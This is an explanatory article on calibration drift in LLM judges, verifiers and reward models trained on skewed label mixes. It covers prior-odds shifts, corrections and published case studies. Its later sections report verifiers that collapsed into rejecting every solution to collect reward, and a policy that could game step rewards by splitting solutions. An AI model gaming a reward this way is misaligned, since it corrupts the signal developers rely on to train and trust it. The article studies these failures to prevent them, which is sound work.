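# Calibration drift in automated graders and reward models trained on skewed samples

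## What it means for a grader's standard to shift

An automated grader is a program that decides whether an AI model's output is good enough, correct or safe. Suppose a language model grades answers to history questions. For the question of when the Berlin Wall fell, the reference answer is 9 November 1989 and the answer under test is "in late 1989". Two competent teachers could disagree about whether to accept it. The grader gives the answer a 0.45 probability of being acceptable and rejects it, because it accepts only answers at 0.5 or above. Its developers had trained it on answers of which half were acceptable. They now retrain it on a new batch of which nine in ten were acceptable, and it accepts the same answer. The question, the answer and the written instructions are unchanged, but the grader's *standard*, which is how good an output must be to pass, has shifted.

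Developers use a grader's verdicts to compare models, to reward a model during training and to block harmful text. If the grader's standard shifts unnoticed, they can mistake the shift for an improvement or decline in the model.

### What graders take in and give out

A *judge* is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to score or accept a model's outputs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as receiving an output, instructions for rating it, and a list of permitted ratings, often just Yes and No. The judge's verdict usually comes from a numerical score. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied a judge that computes one score for the word "Yes" and one for "No" and returns whichever is higher. A small change to those scores flips the verdict only if they were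 already close.

A *verifier* checks whether a solution is correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several kinds: a string comparison with the reference answer, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a program that runs the submitted code against test cases, and a language model that takes the question, reference and answer and outputs YES or NO. Only the language model has a learned standard that a sample could shift; the others follow fixed rules. Developers sometimes specify in the prompt how to treat doubtful cases. The verifier in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) is instructed to answer INCORRECT if it cannot determine correctness, but how much doubt counts as "cannot determine" still depends on the model. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a verifier that both scores models on benchmarks and supplies rewards in training,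 so a shift in its standard would distort both the benchmark scores and the training.

A *reward model* takes in a prompt and a completion and returns a single number, which developers use to train or select the outputs of another model, the *policy*. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common type learns from pairs of completions of which people preferred one. It sets the probability of preferring completion *i* to completion *j* at σ(r_i − r_j), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so this type of model ranks completions but has no pass mark unless someone adds one. Outcome reward models instead learn from single answers labeled correct or incorrect and return a probability of correctness, so the share of correct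 answers in their training data can directly affect the score.

An *output classifier* flags outputs of a given kind, usually harmful ones. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

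### The vocabulary, on one set of numbers

A grader's *cut-off* is the score above which it accepts or flags an output. The *base rate* of an outcome is the share of items in a sample that truly have that outcome, regardless of the grader's scores. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for a judge that checked 1,000 outputs for safety violations. Of those outputs, 83 truly broke the rules, so the base rate of violations was 8.3%.

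| | Output breaks the rules (83) | Output is acceptable (917) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 63 | 133 |
| Judge passes it | 20 | 784 |

If a violation counts as the positive outcome, *sensitivity* is the share of true violations that the judge flags (63 of 83, or 76%), and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes (784 of 917, or 85%). Treating "acceptable" as the positive outcome would swap the two figures.

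Collot and colleagues compared this judge with a second one, which caught only 47 of the 83 violations but raised only 69 false flags. The second judge's accuracy is higher, 90% against 85%, because acceptable outputs dominate the sample and it makes fewer mistakes on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives a more useful comparison because it measures discrimination and criterion separately. *Discrimination*, written d', is how well a grader separates good from bad outputs, regardless of where its cut-off lies. The *criterion*, written c, is where the cut-off lies, and a higher value means that the grader needs more evidence before it flags an output. From the counts, d' is about 1.8 for the first judge and 1.6 for the second, a modest difference. The criterion differs more, at about 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the contrast between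 the judges is mostly in how strict they are.

Accuracy can hide a shift in a grader's standard, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed with five language models that audited restaurant recommendations, some correct and some containing a planted error. The experiment kept the recommendations and evidence fixed and varied, among other things, how much detail the recommending system gave about its own checking. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible auditor wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checking and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one. A test made up only of faulty recommendations would have missed this change. Because the catch rate was already at its ceiling, the experiment cannot rule out that the auditors also got worse at telling correct recommendations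 from faulty ones. Here, the wording of the material under review caused the shift, but a skewed sample could have the same effect.

A grader is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 0.7 probability of being acceptable should be acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) notes that language models that state their confidence in words are poorly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the population of answers being graded. A grader calibrated on a mix that is half acceptable will generally be miscalibrated on one that is 90% acceptable.

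That makes it hard to say whether a shift is a fault. A *borderline item* is an output near the boundary, on which competent people disagree or a grader is close to even odds, and an output can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose a grader cannot fully check a long calculation. If nine in ten calculations from the same source are right, the grader can reasonably give this one a higher probability of being right, provided the source stays as good. With the Berlin Wall answer, the date is well known and the doubt is over how exact an answer has to be, which doesn't depend on how many answers to other questions are good. Guerdan and colleagues call rating tasks of this sort indeterminate, since more than one rating can be correct, and they treat the cut-off as a choice that somebody has to make. A grader that is meant to apply a fixed rule should not change the rule because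 the mix of its training data has changed.

### Three events that go by the name of drift

The grader itself can change when it is retrained or when its supplier updates it. OpenAI says it will keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that rules built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a silent version change in a commercial judge and found that the newer version scored the same items somewhat more leniently. A team that watches only the average score cannot tell such an update from a change in its own product. Li's remedy is to have the current judge repeatedly score *anchor items*, which have fixed human labels and are unaffected by changes in the product.

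The items can also change while the grader stays the same. For example, a policy may learn to write longer answers, or users may start asking harder questions, so that more outputs are close to the cut-off. The grader's sensitivity and specificity may then both fall, even though it would still give every old item the same verdict as before.

Finally, a statistic can move only because the base rate did. If the judge in the table keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but grades 1,000 outputs of which 500 break the rules instead of 83, it will flag about 452 outputs instead of 196. Precision, the share of flags that are right, rises from 32% to 84%, while accuracy falls from 85% to 81%. The judge treats good and bad outputs exactly as it did before, though someone who looked only at the number of flags might conclude that it had become much stricter. Collot and colleagues point out that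 F1, a common summary of precision and sensitivity, also depends on the base rate, as do measures of agreement that correct for chance.

A grader's standard can shift only if the grader itself changes. Even then, an update may change how well it separates good work from bad without changing how strict it is.

### Where skew enters, and why it is common

A *skewed sample* is one in which one outcome greatly outnumbers the other. Skew most obviously enters through the training labels. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a verifier trained by reinforcement learning on imbalanced data began reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task), whereas training on balanced data was relatively stable. Outsiders often cannot tell how skewed a training set is. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of real-world data, examples an algorithm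 selected for labelling, and synthetic examples. The share of harmful items in such a mixture may differ from their share in live traffic.

Skew can also enter through the examples in a prompt, without any training. Ahmad and colleagues showed their judge four marked examples before each answer. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of a fixed set of answers. The judge accepted 86% of the same set when three examples were marked Yes and one No, and 58% when the proportions were reversed. Each ratio was tested with only one set of examples, and the mostly-Yes set also had a different mix of question types, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

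Earlier verdicts in a conversation may work like such examples. When a judge marks fifty answers one after another in the same session, its context for the fiftieth includes its first forty-nine verdicts, and if nearly all the answers were good, nearly all those verdicts are acceptances.

Lastly, a grader's standard can shift with the set on which developers choose a cut-off. The scores stay the same and only the cut-off moves. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sets the cut-offs of its fine-tuned classifiers on a validation set, then tests them on 6,998 pairs of prompt and response, of which only 3.56% (about 249) are harmful. When harmful items are that scarce, a few dozen near the boundary can determine the cut-off.

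Lopsided samples of this kind are normal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a policy on right-or-wrong verdicts, the policy typically makes a group of attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability γ, a group of *k* attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − γ^k − (1 − γ)^k (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, 2026). For eight attempts, that probability is 99% if the policy succeeds half the time, but 34% if it succeeds or fails 95% of the time. Nomand and colleagues found that under uniform sampling most groups were all correct or all incorrect. On sufficiently hard problems, according to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), whole groups stay incorrect for many training steps in a row.

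Labels collected from a weak policy on hard problems will be mostly failures, and those from a strong policy on easy problems will be mostly passes. The skew can reverse within one training run as the policy improves. A batch that mixes easy and hard problems can still be balanced overall. Labels for harmful outputs are imbalanced because such outputs are rare. Collot and colleagues note that violations are costly to collect, that discarding acceptable items to restore balance wastes expensive labels, and that duplicating violations distorts the sample.

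### Two opposite predictions

Standard statistical learning predicts *drift toward the majority*, in which borderline items become more likely to get the verdict that was common in the sample. When nine in ten answers in the data are acceptable, a model reduces its average error by leaning toward acceptance whenever the evidence is weak. If the history grader fully adjusted to its new mix, its odds of acceptance would rise ninefold, and its probability of accepting "in late 1989" would go from 0.45 to 0.88. For a clearly wrong answer, the probability would rise only from 0.02 to 0.16, and the grader would still reject it.

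The rival prediction is *drift toward the minority*, in which borderline items become more likely to get the rarer verdict. Psychologists have observed this in people. When the thing they were looking for became scarce, people began to flag items they had earlier let pass. A grader that behaved the same way would become stricter after a long run of good answers and would reject "in late 1989" more confidently.

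The two predictions disagree about when a grader becomes too lenient, and leniency may be the more dangerous error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that policies exploited overly lenient verifiers, while overly strict ones only diluted the training signal. The evidence is narrow because the experiments trained no model above 4 billion parameters. If the result holds more widely, drift toward the majority is most dangerous when a strong policy passes almost every time, and drift toward the minority is most dangerous when a weak policy almost always fails.

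## How the mix of outcomes in the training data moves the cut-off

In theory, anyone who knows how skewed a training set is can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far it should move a grader's probabilities. The ninefold rise in odds that took "in late 1989" from 0.45 to 0.88 is one example.

### The log of the sample's odds

Let x stand for everything the grader sees: the question, the answer and the reference. The *odds* of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an output is acceptable:

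P(acceptable | x) / P(faulty | x) = [P(x | acceptable) / P(x | faulty)] × [P(acceptable) / P(faulty)]

The first bracket is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more common such an x is among acceptable outputs than among faulty ones. It measures the evidence in the item itself. The second bracket, the *prior odds*, is the ratio of acceptable to faulty outputs in the whole sample. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

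log-odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

Most classifiers learn by minimizing log loss (also called cross-entropy), a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the grader's log-odds therefore approach the sum above, including the log of the prior odds. In a balanced sample, the prior odds are 1 and their log is 0. If 90% of the sample is acceptable, the prior odds are 9, and the model adds their log, 2.20, to the log-odds of every item. At 99% it adds 4.60, and at 10% it subtracts 2.20.

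An example shows where the extra 2.20 comes from. Suppose a balanced training set contains 100 answers as vague as "in late 1989", of which annotators accepted 45 and rejected 55. Someone then keeps only one in nine of the rejected answers throughout the set, without changing any labels, which raises the share of acceptable answers from 50% to 90%. Among the vague answers, 45 accepted ones and about 6 rejected ones remain, so a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will give such an answer a probability of 45/51, or 0.88, of being acceptable.

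*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for a logistic model, which adds a constant, the *intercept*, to a weighted sum of an item's features and converts the total into a probability. When the features of each outcome follow a normal distribution of the same width, the log prior odds appear only in the intercept. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) notes that moving the intercept of such a model has the same effect as moving its decision threshold. A grader trained on the 90% sample that accepts at 0.5 therefore gives the same verdicts as one trained on balanced data that accepts at 0.1.

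Every item's log-odds shift by the same amount, but a verdict changes only if the shift carries them across zero. For the 90% sample, this happens to items that a balanced grader would give a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The range widens as the skew grows. With a sample that is 99% acceptable, it extends down to 0.01, and the grader begins to pass answers that a balanced grader would have rejected with some confidence.

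### Two overlapping curves

How many outputs fall inside the window depends on how well the grader separates good from bad. Suppose each output has a quality score s, and scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for faulty outputs and mean 2 for acceptable ones. Both distributions have variance 1, so d' is 2. The log likelihood ratio is then s²/2 − (s − 2)²/2 = 2s − 2.

On balanced data the log-odds reach zero at s = 1, halfway between the two means. At that cut-off 15.9% of faulty outputs pass and 15.9% of acceptable ones fail. When 90% of the training data is acceptable, the log-odds become 2s − 2 + 2.20, so the cut-off drops to about −0.10. That is below the average score of a faulty output, so 54% of faulty outputs pass, while 1.8% of acceptable ones fail. Discrimination has not changed, but the criterion c has gone from 0 to −1.10, if "acceptable" counts as the positive outcome.

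In general the cut-off moves by the log prior odds divided by d', so the same skew does far more to a weak grader than to a strong one:

| Discrimination (d') | Faulty outputs that pass, balanced data | Faulty outputs that pass, 90% acceptable | Acceptable outputs that fail, 90% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 53.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 0.5% |

With a d' of 1, the scores carry so little information that they rarely outweigh the base rate, and the grader passes nearly everything. Most items are borderline for a grader this weak, so a shift that changes only borderline items can still change many grades.

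The lower cut-off is lenient, but it is the most accurate one if the grader will work on the same mix. With a d' of 2 and 90% of outputs acceptable, a cut-off of −0.10 gives the right verdict 93% of the time. A cut-off of 1 is right only 84% of the time, which is worse than passing everything (90%). Acceptable outputs outnumber faulty ones between those two scores because there are nine times as many of them overall, so rejecting everything in that range causes more mistakes than it prevents.

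The shift becomes an error when the mix changes or when the grader is supposed to apply a fixed standard. On a batch that is half acceptable, the lowered cut-off is right 72% of the time, against 84% for the original. If only 10% of the batch is acceptable, as when a grader tuned on a strong policy's outputs is used on a weak policy's, the lowered cut-off is right 51% of the time and the original is still right 84% of the time. Even on the 90% mix, a cut-off of 1 is the best choice for someone who thinks passing a faulty output is nine times as bad as failing an acceptable one.

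### Skew by outcome and skew by input

The derivation assumed that only the shares of the two outcomes changed, and that faulty outputs still look the way they did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this *label shift*, meaning that P(x | outcome) stays fixed while P(outcome) changes. They give the example of a pneumonia detector that was trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and that flags 5% of patients in January. Pneumonia causes the same signs on an X-ray in both months but is more common in January, so a detector with August's prior will tend to underestimate the probability of pneumonia when the X-ray is unclear.

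Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but P(outcome | x), the probability of an outcome given the input, does not. In the earlier example, annotators accepted 45 of the 100 vague history answers. Suppose the developers remove nothing and instead add many easy questions with exact, correct answers, until 90% of the set is acceptable. The set is then as lopsided as the thinned one, but annotators still accepted 45 of the 100 vague answers, so a model that reproduces frequencies will still put such an answer at 0.45. Selecting examples by input therefore doesn't change the ideal model, unlike selecting them by outcome.

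Statisticians have long drawn the same distinction under other names. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) explains that a researcher who samples at random within categories of the explanatory variables can use the same model as for a random sample, but sampling within categories of the outcome requires a correction.

Skewed inputs can also move the cut-off in real graders, which are not ideal. One reason is that a model may be *misspecified*, or unable to represent the true rule. Suppose that essays ought to pass at a score of 1 and calculations at 3, but the grader can apply only a single cut-off to both. Training will put that cut-off somewhere between the two, and closer to 1 if most of the examples are essays, which makes the grader lenient on calculations. Another reason is thin data. If the training set contains three vague answers instead of 100, the model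 has little evidence about how to grade them and may default to whatever was common in the rest of the set.

For the Berlin Wall answer, a batch with more good answers to other questions is a case of covariate shift. For the calculation that a grader cannot fully check, label shift is the more natural model, because correctness is hidden and shows only through symptoms, much as pneumonia does. But selecting on the outcome can override this distinction. If a team keeps every flagged output and a tenth of the rest, that selection will change an ideal grader's judgments on both kinds of item.

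Selecting examples by outcome can cause errors that no adjustment of the cut-off will fix. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the healthy population. The patients differ not only in having cancer but also in having sought care and found the right specialist. A grader's training data would have a similar problem if the faulty outputs came from a weak model and the acceptable ones from a strong model. The grader could do well on such data by learning to recognize each model's style.

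### What scarcity does to a real network

The log prior odds formula assumes unlimited data. When one outcome is scarce, other effects also apply, and several push in the same direction. King and Zeng found that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events even after allowing for their rarity, and that the bias can matter in samples of thousands. Their own data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in given years, of which only 1,042 were at war. A grader trained on few faulty examples might likewise lean toward acceptance somewhat more than the formula predicts.

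When training data contains few faulty examples, it also covers few kinds of fault. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the standard correction for skew assumes that a class looks the same in training and in use, and argues that a handful of examples cannot represent the variety that will appear in use. If no training example contained a fabricated citation, a grader may fail to flag one, and making the grader stricter overall is a clumsy remedy.

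Skew also affects how a network arranges classes internally. Late in training on balanced data, many networks settle into a symmetric pattern called *neural collapse*, in which the items of each class end up close to a single point and the points for different classes are equally far apart. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network cannot converge to this pattern while its average loss differs from class to class, as it typically does on skewed data. Under severe imbalance, theory predicts *minority collapse*, in which the directions that represent the rare classes merge and the network can no longer tell one rare class from another. This is a greater danger for a grader that sorts faults into several rare types than for one with a single rare verdict, which has no other rare verdict to merge with. A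 grader with several rare types might still reject both fabricated citations and arithmetic slips but confuse the two.

The usual remedy for skew is to weight the loss. If faulty outputs are nine times scarcer, the training procedure multiplies the penalty for errors on them by nine, so that both outcomes count equally in total. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of these weights can fade in neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, using weights that ranged from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. The weights had a large influence early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs showed no clear relation to them. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models, each a majority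 vote over nine runs, agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

A large network can classify every training item correctly. After that, it can keep lowering its loss just by making its scores more extreme, and the items closest to the boundary come to account for most of the remaining loss. For linear networks, theory shows that the boundary ends up in the middle of the widest gap between the classes. The location of that gap depends on where the items lie, so counting some of them nine times does not change it.

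When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, however, their network assigned more test images to the larger class, and weights meant to offset the deletion did not restore the balance. The two-curve example suggests why. The highest score averages about 3.2 among 1,000 faulty outputs but only about 1.5 among ten. A small sample rarely contains the most extreme cases of its class, so a network that places its boundary in the gap between the two classes' samples will put it too far into the scarce class's range. This drift also favors the majority, but it does not come from the prior odds, so there is no reason to expect subtracting their log to cancel it exactly.

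Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading mathematically, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. But importance weights probably still influence a judge that has had ordinary fine-tuning. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions needed over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect. The size of the influence therefore depends on settings that have nothing to do with the skew, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine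 Learning* (2024) notes of regularization and batch normalization.

Where weights do have an effect, they can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a network on versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, and compared plain training with weights inversely proportional to each class's frequency. When the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest, weighting raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7%. At a ratio of 100 it lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 38.2%, and at 200 from 36.8% to 25.3%. At a ratio of 200, a mistake on an image from the rarest class counts as much as 200 mistakes on images from the most common class, so a few possibly untypical images have a large influence on training.

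### Running the formula backward

If a skewed sample adds a known constant to the log-odds, the obvious repair is to subtract it. For logistic regression, King and Zeng's version, which the online chapter *Rare Events* sets out, lowers the intercept by

ln [ (1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ) ]

where ȳ is the share of positive items in the sample and τ is their share in the population. For a grader that learned from data that was 90% acceptable and will work on a balanced stream, this comes to ln 9, or the familiar 2.20. The model needs no retraining.

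*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a correction for changed base rates that applies to any classifier that returns probabilities. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Menon and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks with many classes and call it *logit adjustment* (a logit is the raw score that a network turns into a probability). A developer can subtract the log of each class's frequency from that class's logit after training. Alternatively, the developer can add the log frequency to each logit in the training loss and leave it out when using the network, whose scores are then already free of the skew. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, *balanced error* (the average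 of the error rates on the separate classes) fell from 38.7% to 34.0% with adjustment after training and to 33.6% with the adjusted loss. On a skewed version of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it fell from 27.2% to 22.6% and 22.3%, respectively.

On CIFAR-10, multiplying the correction by a tuned factor reduced the error further, to 19.1%. A factor of 1 would have been best if the network had learned exactly the class frequencies of its training set. Menon and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to networks being poorly calibrated. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the prior a model has learned by averaging the model's predictions, and corrects for that instead. This added 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy to a range of existing methods on two image collections. The log of the sample's odds is best taken as a first estimate of how far a trained network has moved.

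All of these corrections need the base rate in deployment, which developers often do not know. They can estimate it without new labels if they know the grader's error rates. The judge that checked 1,000 outputs for safety violations flagged 75.9% of the true violations and 14.5% of the acceptable outputs. If it flags 452 of 1,000 new outputs, the new base rate b satisfies 0.759b + 0.145(1 − b) = 0.452, so b is 0.50. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and show that it works even with an inaccurate or badly calibrated classifier. It fails if the classifier never predicts one of the classes, which they say can happen when a class is rare and the evidence for it is weak. If a grader passes every output, its verdicts cannot be used to estimate how many are faulty, though its underlying probabilities may still be usable.

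Saerens and colleagues use those probabilities directly. Their procedure takes the training base rate as its first estimate, corrects each item's probability to match that estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new one. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles, which took at most five rounds in their simulations. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal shares of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and the calculation from error rates gave 18.1%.

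Both methods assume label shift and an unchanged grader. After an unannounced update to the grader, the correction would wrongly count the update's effect as a change in the base rate.

Resampling changes the training data instead of the outputs, by discarding common items or repeating rare ones until the classes are even. This sets the log prior odds to zero before training starts. Resampling combines badly with the other corrections. Menon and colleagues warn that adjusting both the loss and the finished scores removes the same constant twice, and the same reasoning applies to resampled data. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that on a skewed version of CIFAR-100, resampling alone gave 64.3% accuracy on the common classes and 18.2% on the rare ones. Logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% and 26.1%. Using both raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31.4% but lowered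 accuracy on the common ones to 48.7%, and overall accuracy was lower than with either method alone.

In the two-curve example, a double correction would move the cut-off from −0.10 past 1 to 2.10, where 54% of *acceptable* outputs fail. Someone who saw only the verdicts could easily mistake this for drift toward the minority. When a grader has become stricter as faults became rarer, its developers may have corrected for the skew twice, and this is worth checking before looking for a counterpart to the human tendency.

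### The price of balanced training

Training on equal numbers of each outcome avoids the lenient cut-off but distorts the probabilities. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives an output a 0.9 probability of being faulty, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were even, so the factor of 9 comes entirely from the evidence. If only 1% of outputs in deployment are faulty, the prior odds there are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, so the true probability is about 8%. The score would have to reach 0.99 before the output was as likely to be faulty as not.

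A developer who treats the 0.9 as a real probability will therefore overestimate the number of faults many times over. The verdicts are also less accurate on the deployment mix than they could be. Saerens and colleagues trained networks on three medical data sets with 50 cases of each class, then tested them on patients of whom 20% belonged to the rarer class. Without correction, the networks classified 67.4% of the diabetes cases, 68.0% of the liver cases and 91.3% of the breast cancer cases correctly. Correcting for the true base rate raised these figures to 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%, and correcting for an estimated base rate achieved most of that gain. The correction helped least for breast cancer, where the network already separated the classes well, as expected from the division by d'.

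Balanced data can still be worth collecting. Lipton and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows what mix of outcomes the classifier will be used on, because their method can correct the result later. King and Zeng advise researchers to collect every available war and only a small fraction of the peaceful cases, as long as they correct the model afterward. This can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

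If a grader's developers need probabilities, or the fewest mistakes on a known stream of outputs, they should adjust its scores to the deployment base rate. If the grader has to apply one standard to both strong and weak policies, they should leave the cut-off unchanged and stop reading its scores as probabilities. Even then, the cut-off from a 50:50 training set isn't necessarily the right one. It falls where the evidence for each verdict is equally strong, and a written rule, such as one about how exact a date must be, could well put it somewhere else.

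## Judges and verifiers trained on lopsided labels

Much of the evidence about skewed labels in real graders comes from developers who had a problem while building a judge or verifier and described their fix. Some used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce verdicts that people or a stronger model have given. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own verdicts and earns a reward for each correct one. Both methods had problems, but the worst failures, in which a verifier gave nearly every solution the same verdict, came from reinforcement learning.

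### A judge that gave too many fours

*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Themis, a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. Its developers had GPT-4 score answers from five other models, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the results. An early version had an extreme tendency to give answers a 4. The developers then found that about 56% of the training records had that score. They deleted some of those records to even out the distribution and retrained the judge.

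| | Average distance from the human score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Early Themis, all records | 1.068 | 0.455 |
| Themis after the deletions | 0.908 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4, the teacher | 0.868 | 0.509 |

The agreement measure gives 1 for an exact match, 0.25 for a miss by one point and 0 for a larger miss. The deletions closed four-fifths of the gap to GPT-4 in average distance but only about a fifth of the gap in agreement. This suggests that the new version improved mostly by avoiding large misses, such as a 4 for an answer that people scored 1, and did not match the exact score much more often. The early version was probably too lenient as well, since human scores on a later version of the same benchmark averaged only 2.9.

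A judge can give a score even more often than its training data did, because developers often have it output only its most probable score. Suppose 56% of the training records have a score of 4 and each of the other four scores has 11%. By the prior-odds formula, the judge would give a 3 rather than a 4 only if the evidence in an answer favored a 3 by more than five to one. If the evidence is weaker than that for most answers, most answers get a 4.

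Deleting records also made the training set smaller, which may itself have helped. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained judges on randomly chosen sets of different sizes, and performance peaked at the smallest size, 800 records. They attribute this to flaws in the evaluations GPT-4 had written. They could have separated the two effects by comparing their results with those from deleting the same number of records at random. The balance of scores probably mattered too, because the new version's scores were less concentrated on a single value.

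A bias of this kind can spread to other models if the judge selects their training data. *RecGPT Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2025) describes a recommender system for the shopping app Taobao that includes a language model trained partly on its own outputs. Language-model judges help people decide which outputs are good enough to keep, and one round of this self-training used 21,100 of those outputs. If such a judge were too lenient, the next version of the model would learn from the faulty outputs it accepted.

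### Verifiers that rejected everything

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy and a verifier in alternation on mathematics problems. The verifier reads a solution, comments on each step and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. It earns 1 if the verdict is right, as judged by comparing the solution's answer with the reference answer, and up to 0.8 more for following the required format. Early in training the policy got most problems wrong, so "incorrect" was usually the right verdict, and the verifier soon began giving it every time.

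The policy in this method learns partly from the verifier's comments on its steps, so the collapse harms the policy too. In a solution with *K* steps, each step earns 1/*K* if the verifier approves it and −1/*K* if it does not. If the verifier rejected every step, the step rewards would depend only on the number of steps. Each step would lose 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 0.2 in a five-step solution, so the policy could improve its step rewards by splitting the same argument into more steps.

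*Critique to Verify* describes a similar case of reward hacking. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the verifier, Mirror-Verifier, quickly came to label nearly all solutions False. The reward was accurate, but a verifier could be right about three times in four on this data by always answering False. Training on a 1:1 mix of correct and wrong solutions solved the problem.

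Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, report a verifier that collapsed when trained without reference answers. Their own method has a model solve each problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the same model to verify solutions against that provisional label. The collapse occurred in a baseline that combined majority-vote labels with an earlier method, in which a model checks its solution and revises it if the check fails. The baseline did not balance "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, it ended up rejecting nearly every solution, whether correct or wrong. Because the model revises whatever it rejects, its final accuracy also dropped, from around 45% to almost nothing.

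It is less clear that a surplus of one label caused this last collapse. Pan and colleagues attribute it to wrong solutions varying more than solutions that reach the majority answer, which tend to resemble one another. They argue that the verifier overfitted to the features of the wrong solutions. Their own method avoided the collapse, but it used both equal numbers of each label and a different learning algorithm from the baseline, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from balance.

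### Why a constant verdict pays

A verifier that always gives the same verdict earns an average reward equal to the share of items for which that verdict is right. If 75% of solutions are wrong, always answering "incorrect" earns 0.75. A verifier that checks each solution, and correctly judges 70% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones, earns only 0.70. Untrained models may do worse. Before training, the three small models that Pan and colleagues used were right about their own solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems only 54% to 57% of the time.

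The verifier in this example could do better by applying a stricter cut-off to the same evidence. On the two-curve model of the previous section, its best cut-off would accept only 30% of the correct solutions and 6% of the wrong ones. It would score 0.78, just 0.03 more than it would by rejecting everything. If 90% of solutions were wrong, the advantage would shrink to about 0.002. Checking solutions therefore barely improves a weak verifier's score until it gets better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and a run of unlucky acceptances could easily outweigh the gain.

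Supervised training has a limiting mechanism that reinforcement learning lacks. *RL Tango* and *Critique to Verify* both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The verifier writes several verdicts for each solution, five in one paper and 16 in the other. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each verdict's reward and normally divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

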